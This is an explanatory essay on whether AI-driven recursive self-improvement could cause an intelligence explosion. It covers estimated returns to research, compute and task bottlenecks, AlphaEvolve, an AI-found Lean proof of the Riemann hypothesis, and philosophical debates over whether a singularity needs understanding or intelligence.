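The loop runs away if *m* is larger than *b*, and researchers can determine this from past data without measuring either one. If software has been improving at a steady rate, growing effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio *m*/*b* therefore equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both on a logarithmic scale. If this ratio, called the return to research, is above 1, a loop in which AI does the research accelerates.

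*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that effort, including compute, has roughly tripled each year. It lists several estimates of how fast software has improved, which imply very different returns to that effort.

| What the estimate covers | Software improvement per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
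| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

More careful studies also give results on both sides of 1. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated a return of 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives about 0.83 for computer chess. Chess has unusually good data on progress, but it may be a poor guide to language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, put the return between 1 and 4 and concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing.

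All these figures come from years in which compute was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain came from innovations that help more at larger scale, while Epoch AI suggests that most of it came from better data. If either is right, the historical return overstates what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a different test. Assuming a return to research of 1, it calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity over roughly the period between the two models. Even that gain, which is probably overstated, works out to about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

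This result could easily be wrong. If the whole gain came in the last eight points, the gain would be 19% a point. If the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The paper concludes that the loop is probably not strong enough yet but is getting stronger.

### Tasks that AI can't do

The basic equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption. It models research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can improve by becoming able to do more tasks, or by doing more work per unit of compute on those it can already do.

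Neither improvement is enough alone. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit the overall pace. If it learns new tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more work.

How much the remaining human tasks limit research depends on how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. In that case, if people do only the last 10% of tasks, they can all concentrate on those, and research speeds up at most tenfold, however much AI labour there is. Tadepalli's formula for the maximum speedup is (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)), where *h* is the share of tasks left to people. With 10% of tasks left, the maximum is 100-fold if σ is 0.5 and about 370-fold at his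 preferred value of 0.61.

Using his central estimates, Tadepalli finds a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. He then drew each input at random from its plausible range 200,000 times, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle.

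The higher figure, for new tasks, is less certain than it looks. Tadepalli uses 96 of METR's test tasks to estimate how research tasks vary in length, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the work still done by people. But METR chose those tasks to test models, and they may not match the mix of tasks in a researcher's working week. Some short tasks, such as deciding which project to drop, could also be harder to automate than long ones.

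### Experiments and chips

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. This is a large omission, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. AIs that do research also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

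Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether more labour can make up for a lack of compute. In their main model it largely can, but in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, it hardly can. The results differ because they depend on how large experiments need to be. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments of a fixed size. AI research that improves software therefore eases its own shortage of compute if small experiments are informative, but not if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the best models. Small experiments may also miss ideas that, like the transformer, help most at larger scale.

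One reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Another is that no shortage has shown up so far. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

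Chip production is also harder to speed up than software progress, because making more chips takes factories, electricity and money. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Better AI can bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but this loop is slower than one that runs entirely on software, and people can block it. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

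A shortage of chips may limit an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated AI research with compute held constant. It found that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than 3 times faster than the recent pace and might be more than 10 times faster, but would not be 30 times faster without a major paradigm change.

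### Speed-ups that fade and speed-ups that compound

A speed-up fades if AI is good at improving only part of the process. Suppose half the cost of training comes from steps that AI can make cheaper and half from steps it can't. Even if AI makes the first half free, training becomes only twice as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls these temporary speed-ups "growth spurts" and describes them as likely. The avalanche of pretraining advances that Pachocki expects could be one of them.

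A speed-up can also last without compounding. With *b* = 1 and *m* = 0.5, the loop is too weak to run away. If research effort grows with the number of chips, software settles at half the chips' growth rate. If AI does the research, effort depends on both chips and software, and software settles at the same growth rate as the chips. AI has permanently doubled software's growth rate without causing an explosion. So a doubling like the one METR measured does not by itself show that the loop is strong enough to run away. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds.

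People who follow the field closely disagree about which kind of speed-up to expect. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make models dramatically different in nature. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that in November 2026 Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Both numbers are defensible because estimates of returns vary so widely.

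It may be hard to tell early on from the pace of progress whether growth will explode or slow down. If *m* − *b* is 0.1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 11.2 and 10.4, and growth eventually explodes. If *m* − *b* is −0.1, they take 12.9 and 13.8, and growth slows down. After three years, the two paths differ by only a few months, which is less than the uncertainty in most measures of software progress. The difference will show much sooner if *m* − *b* is far from zero.

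Data on what goes into research would help more. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies also track the number of researchers, how they distribute compute, and how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of staff. To find out whether labour can replace compute, a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

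Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives figures on how the company allocates compute and how much of its research AI performs. By the company's count, Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is very fast automation, but it doesn't necessarily speed up progress. If *m* is smaller than *b*, a company could automate all of its research and still see progress slow down on a fixed number of chips. The compute figures are more useful for judging acceleration, because they could show whether progress sped up when researchers got more help or when they got more chips.

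### No term for understanding

The growth equation has no term for understanding. *A* rises whenever a method needs less compute, whether or not anyone knows why it works, so batch normalization would have raised *A* by its full effect even while its explanation was wrong. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits current AI better than mathematics does, because mathematicians want theories that people can understand, while AI companies mainly want recipes that work. He also argues that deep learning has needed little new theory so far.

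Understanding could still matter by changing the exponents. If trial and error runs out of good ideas sooner than research guided by theory, then *b* is larger for researchers who don't understand their own methods, and the feedback loop is more likely to die out. The published estimates can't be used to test this, because they come from a period when people were doing both kinds of research at once.

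## Whether a singularity needs understanding or genuine intelligence

If the growth equation is roughly right, AI research could speed up without anyone knowing why its methods work. Understanding can be missing in three places. The makers of a system may not know why it works, the system may succeed at a task without understanding what it is doing, and people may be unable to follow a system's results even when they can confirm that they are correct. These distinctions matter for the common reply that a real singularity would need real intelligence, or at least real understanding, because an argument about one case may not apply to the others.

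### What the definitions require

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the term "singularity" famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. These would drive progress much faster than people can, partly by creating still more intelligent entities in even less time. He called this a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

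Vinge held that a singularity requires superhuman intelligence. John von Neumann had earlier spoken of ever faster technology approaching a singularity, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge wrote, people would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". But he did not require that anyone understand the new minds. He expected the event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it, and imagined one of them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters".

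The philosopher David Chalmers turned I. J. Good's old argument into steps that people can dispute one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

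Each step assumes that no disaster, ban or loss of interest prevents it. The last step also needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good took this for granted. The estimates of the return to research are attempts to test whether something like this thesis is true of AI software.

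Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, which avoids the question of whether a machine could be genuinely intelligent. He argues that a system whose answers appear superintelligent will transform the world whether or not it is conscious or has a mind. His conclusion is therefore compatible with the view that machines only imitate thought.

He then offers a version that doesn't rely on intelligence. It requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of G is proportionately better at making systems with G. People must also be able to build a system with more of G than they have. The third requirement is a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises when G rises enough. If all this holds and nothing interferes, both G and H explode.

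The link between G and H matters as much as the explosion in G. Suppose G is programming ability, H is scientific reasoning, and H gains one point each time G grows tenfold. Ten doublings of G, a factor of about a thousand, would add only three points to H. Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. An explosion in one ability could therefore leave most of life largely unchanged.

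| Meaning of "singularity" | Does it need superhuman intelligence? | Does it need anyone to understand how? |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Yes | No |
| Chalmers's main argument | Yes, judged by behaviour | No |
| Chalmers's version with G and H | No, only a capacity that amplifies itself | No |
| Loose sense: ever faster change with unpredictable results | No | No |

The first row is uncertain because Vinge wrote of computers that are "awake", so he may have meant more than behaviour. But none of these definitions requires the makers to know how their machine works, and only the stricter ones require the machine to be intelligent. The remaining question is whether a process that lacks understanding could in fact produce a singularity.

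### Evolution as a precedent

Natural selection is the best evidence that a singularity could happen without understanding. Organisms reproduce with small random changes, and the changes that help survival spread. Nothing in the process represents a goal or a theory, yet it produced eyes, wings and human brains. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this competence without comprehension. He compared it with Alan Turing's discovery that a machine can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is, and argued that comprehension is built from abilities that don't involve it.

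Yudkowsky and Soares apply the point to machine learning in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*. The algorithm that adjusts a network's connections doesn't require its users to understand intelligence, and the field has made much progress with it. Past methods worked even when their success was credited to the wrong cause, which supports this argument.

Chalmers uses evolution for a slightly stronger argument. If a process with no foresight produced human-level intelligence, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He mentions possible objections, for example that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. This is hard to rule out, because there would be no observers on planets where evolution had failed to produce intelligence.

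Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without anyone understanding it, but gives no reason to think that a process without understanding would be quick. Evolution took billions of years, and Erdil's upper limit for its computation is about 10^15 times what AI developers had used by 2025.

### Accelerations without smarter minds

*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, argues that the singularity has already happened and was over by the end of 1918. Shalizi finds all the usual signs in the industrial revolution, including growth that long-range forecasts could not predict, a disorienting change in how people lived, and vast inhuman information processors. He identifies these processors as markets and bureaucracies, which he describes as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

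He introduces this as a "semi-crank pet notion", and it's partly a joke about science fiction, but it is still a good counterexample to the idea that only a superhuman mind could make old trends useless. Vinge could fairly answer that he meant something else. The notion is a weaker counterexample to the claim that a singularity needs understanding, because markets and bureaucracies are made of people who each understand their own small part.

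The economist Robin Hanson described the history of the human economy as a series of roughly exponential growth modes. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth sped up by a factor of about 250 in the first transition and about 67 in the second. If it sped up by a similar factor again, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

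People's brains barely changed between the last foragers and the first factory owners, so neither the jump to farming nor the jump to industry came from greater individual intelligence. But two jumps are a very small sample, and the figures for early economies are mostly guesses based on population. Hanson also thinks the most likely cause of the next jump is machines that can replace human workers.

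In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI might improve rapidly without any one machine that resembles a mind. In his account, AI develops as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded task. One service might write code, another test it and a third design chips. Developing AI also consists of tasks, so services can take over more and more of that work and the whole collection improves faster, without any service having to rewrite itself or have an aim beyond finishing its job.

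Similarly, AI companies reported in 2026 that agents monitored training runs well but wrote serving code badly. Drexler's model has no single self-improving agent, but it still involves intelligence, because he expects the services together to do everything a superintelligence could. Whether to call the collection intelligent is then mostly a choice of words. The practical question, raised by Tadepalli's model, is whether people will still have to do some necessary task.

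### Search with an automatic checker

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, makes discoveries by trial and selection. It works on any problem whose solution is a program, or something a program can produce, as long as a computer can score the result.

1. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs a candidate program and returns a score.
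2. The system picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, together with their scores.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The system stores the promising programs, keeps some variety among them and goes back to step 2.

The checker lets the system improve even when most proposals are bad. If one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, one picked at random will almost certainly not be, but a search that tests 5,000 has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. Neither the language model nor the checker has to represent why the winning proposal is better, and the developer doesn't have to know why either.

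AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters and beat it in about a fifth. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. The rule is short, readable code that engineers can study, so this kind of search doesn't always produce opaque results.

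AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. This is literally self-improvement, since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write its proposals. But it is far from an intelligence explosion, because halving the training time would take about 69 successive cuts of that size, and later cuts would presumably be harder to find.

AlphaEvolve's search is guided by a language model that learned from an enormous amount of code that people wrote, so its proposals are far better than random edits. When the developers ran the system with only a small language model, the results got worse. The network probably stores the understanding of past programmers in some form. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a discovery doesn't need an explanation, but not that search can succeed without a capable model making the proposals.

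Vinge had a related doubt about speed. He asked whether a dog whose mind ran very fast could live a thousand years and have it "add up to any human insight". This is a good warning against treating a million quick, mediocre researchers as one brilliant one. But a dog has nothing to check its guesses and no way to store what earlier dogs learned. Natural selection, which has even less of a mind than a dog, produced human insight because it kept what worked.

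### The Riemann proof

Mathematics in 2026 is the best test of whether progress needs people who can follow the results. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody can yet explain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted computer-checked proofs, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

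With Lean, mathematicians can be sure of a theorem without following its proof. A person reads the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, which are short, and a program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that checks confirmed the hypothesis was stated correctly in the code and proved without altering a definition or using a loophole in the software. Independent groups also ran several different checking programs, so, as Williams points out, the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs.

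Alpöge released no explanatory paper. He first said that a written version would run to over 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the Lean version long on purpose (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real figure is about 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge also bets that most of the material is unnecessary, so a much shorter proof may be possible, and the current length is a poor guide to how hard the idea is to understand.

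*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, sorts the steps of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was the broadest, with steps spread over the equivalent of 12 fields and 29% of the links between steps joining different fields. Zador compares the approach with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He also suggests that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to run in their heads, so a proof too big for that might work just as well without people feeling they understand it.

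The map fits that picture but is weak evidence for it. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, sorted the files automatically by their names, and a proof of 17 million lines can range more widely than a shorter one. The map also shows the finished proof, which is a poor guide to how Claude searched for it.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede question whether the Lean code counts as a proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that a mathematician can in principle check it without having to trust anyone. The Lean code doesn't meet that standard. Their argument is about what mathematicians should value, and it gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

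Two months earlier, 25 Fields medalists had made a broader complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and others, 2026). The declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but it calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the main goal of conceptual understanding. A famous problem used to be a good landmark because solving it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medalists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will break this process. They also say that ideas conceived by AI will never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them.

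Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies from Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He says mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. Doğan is more sympathetic but notes that universities have rewarded the production of papers for decades. He finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at what the institutions rewarded.

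The medalists are probably right about what their profession would lose, but the loss might not slow mathematics down. Yates notes that hundreds of theorems rest on the Riemann hypothesis. They no longer need to assume it, although nobody knows why it is true. A Lean file can likewise use any earlier theorem by name without revisiting its proof. New results can therefore build on theorems whose proofs nobody has followed, as long as they need only the statements of those theorems.

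The ideas inside a proof are harder to reuse. In August, Claude failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis but produced another new result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then worked to understand how it related to earlier results. That takes time, and in October OpenAI released 706 results at once. In his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao proposed that the profession give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. If AI systems can find and reuse the ideas in their own proofs, progress won't have to wait for people to understand those proofs, but people will know less and less about why the results are true.

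### Objections from the world outside the computer

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked extensively with evolutionary algorithms, did not expect search to produce runaway progress in any field. He argued that search can learn about the real world only as far as someone can simulate that world, and that most simulations are badly incomplete. He cited John Koza, who had spent about 20 years evolving programs and had produced about 20 useful inventions, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate. Szabo expected large gains in such areas and small ones elsewhere.

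Part of Szabo's argument has proved wrong. Language models have learned a great deal from text such as Wikipedia, with no simulator, although Szabo wrote that such a store of knowledge was nearly meaningless to a computer. The rest of the argument has held up well, since the fastest recent progress has come in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Williams raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

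Szabo denies the transition itself, as well as objecting to the word "intelligence". The best reply is that much of AI research is checkable. A computer can measure a model's loss or the speed of a training run, so a loop could run there even if it ran nowhere else. Whether better AI research also produced better medicine or better government would then depend on the link between G and H. METR's finding that models could not yet design a useful evaluation suggests that even AI research isn't fully checkable.

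Trial and error in the physical world is also slow. The forum post *The Anti-Singularity* describes a possible future in which most systems resemble biology, where evolution has accumulated details that no simple theory explains. AI would still be powerful there because it could try many more possibilities than people could. But no machine would understand everything, and people would look after a variety of specialised programs.

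Suppose a success takes 1,000 attempts on average. If a computer can test each attempt in a minute, one machine needs about 17 hours. If each attempt is a six-month trial on patients and a company can run 20 at a time, the work takes 25 years. Better judgement can reduce the number of attempts, and more laboratories can run more of them at once, but neither makes a patient's disease progress faster. Several commenters on the post accepted the premise about biology but rejected the conclusion. One replied that a general AI could build and run the specialised programs itself, so the world would get to the same place more slowly. That seems right, because slow trials would delay a transition in medicine or manufacturing but not necessarily prevent it.

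An invention changes little until people use it. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, making useful products, and getting people to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, since organisations, laws and habits change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them.

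This is a strong argument against a sudden change in the whole economy. It applies less to a sudden change inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools within weeks and face few regulators in doing so. A company's models could improve very quickly while hospitals and courts carried on much as before. By Vinge's standard, that might be only a glut of riches that society had not absorbed, unless the models became superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that ability alone gives a machine much power over the world, so they would not expect even superhuman models to change everything at once.

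### Objections to the word "intelligence"

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible because intelligence depends on its setting. In his view, a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and most human ability is stored in books, tools and institutions. He wrote that people with exceptional IQs usually lead fairly ordinary lives. He also argued that no single human could design an AI from nothing, so there is no reason to think a single AI could design a better one. He considered science one of several existing systems that improve themselves, and thought it had made only steady progress despite exponentially growing resources.

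Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, agreed with more of this than he had expected to. He accepted that intelligence alone rarely gives people their influence, and he saw little use in thinking of algorithms as a new species. But he argued that simulating a population of even average humans, in greater numbers and at higher speeds, would speed up science. He also thought science was already accelerating, because people use its results to make better tools, which produce more results. This feedback loop can work without any part of it being a genius or even having a mind.

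Barak rejects the picture of a superhuman machine but accepts the acceleration. Chollet's argument about individual minds works well against Good's lone ultraintelligent machine but hardly applies to Drexler's services, which are as much a part of a larger system as any human. Only his claim about steady progress would rule out a transition, and that claim depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

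A more recent objection is that models pass tests without having stable concepts. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked several language models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94% of the time but often failed to apply the concepts. One explained a rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't. A person who can explain the scheme would rarely make this mistake, so a test designed for people can overestimate a model.

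Keyon Vafa and colleagues found something similar in physics the same year. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, they then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The law they recovered from its predictions was nonsense, and it changed with the sample of planets. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning what causes them.

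Both studies used models that are now old, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better. Even taken at face value, the results bear mainly on whether a system understands what it is doing. They would limit a transition if unstable concepts caused unpredictable mistakes, since a few errors can ruin a long task. But where a checker exists, most of the mistakes waste only computing time. A mathematician can use a theorem about primes that Claude has proved and Lean has checked without settling whether Claude has a stable concept of a prime number. The objection is much stronger in medicine or policy, where no such checker exists.

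In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), using Vinge's definition. They wrote that a singularity needs machines that improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that present systems do neither. A model's connections are fixed once training ends, so it doesn't learn from what it does. To improve it, people have to start another training run. There is also no single scale on which machines could overtake people, because machines are far ahead at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do.

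The point about fixed connections is true of a single model but overlooks how its successor is made. If a model helps write the code and choose the experiments for the next one, there is a feedback loop, even though no model changes while it runs. Species likewise evolve although no animal rewrites its own genes during its life. Riemer and Peter's claim that people still start and direct this loop is stronger, and METR's findings at Anthropic three months later support it.

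Their point about the ladder is a fair criticism of anyone who ranks machines and people on one scale, but it would not rule out Chalmers's version, which only requires a single capacity, such as programming, to amplify itself. Altman is therefore wrong if he meant what Vinge meant. If he meant more loosely that change has become very fast and hard to predict, many mathematicians would have agreed with him by November. But he names no trend that has stopped being useful for prediction, so there is little to check in his remark.
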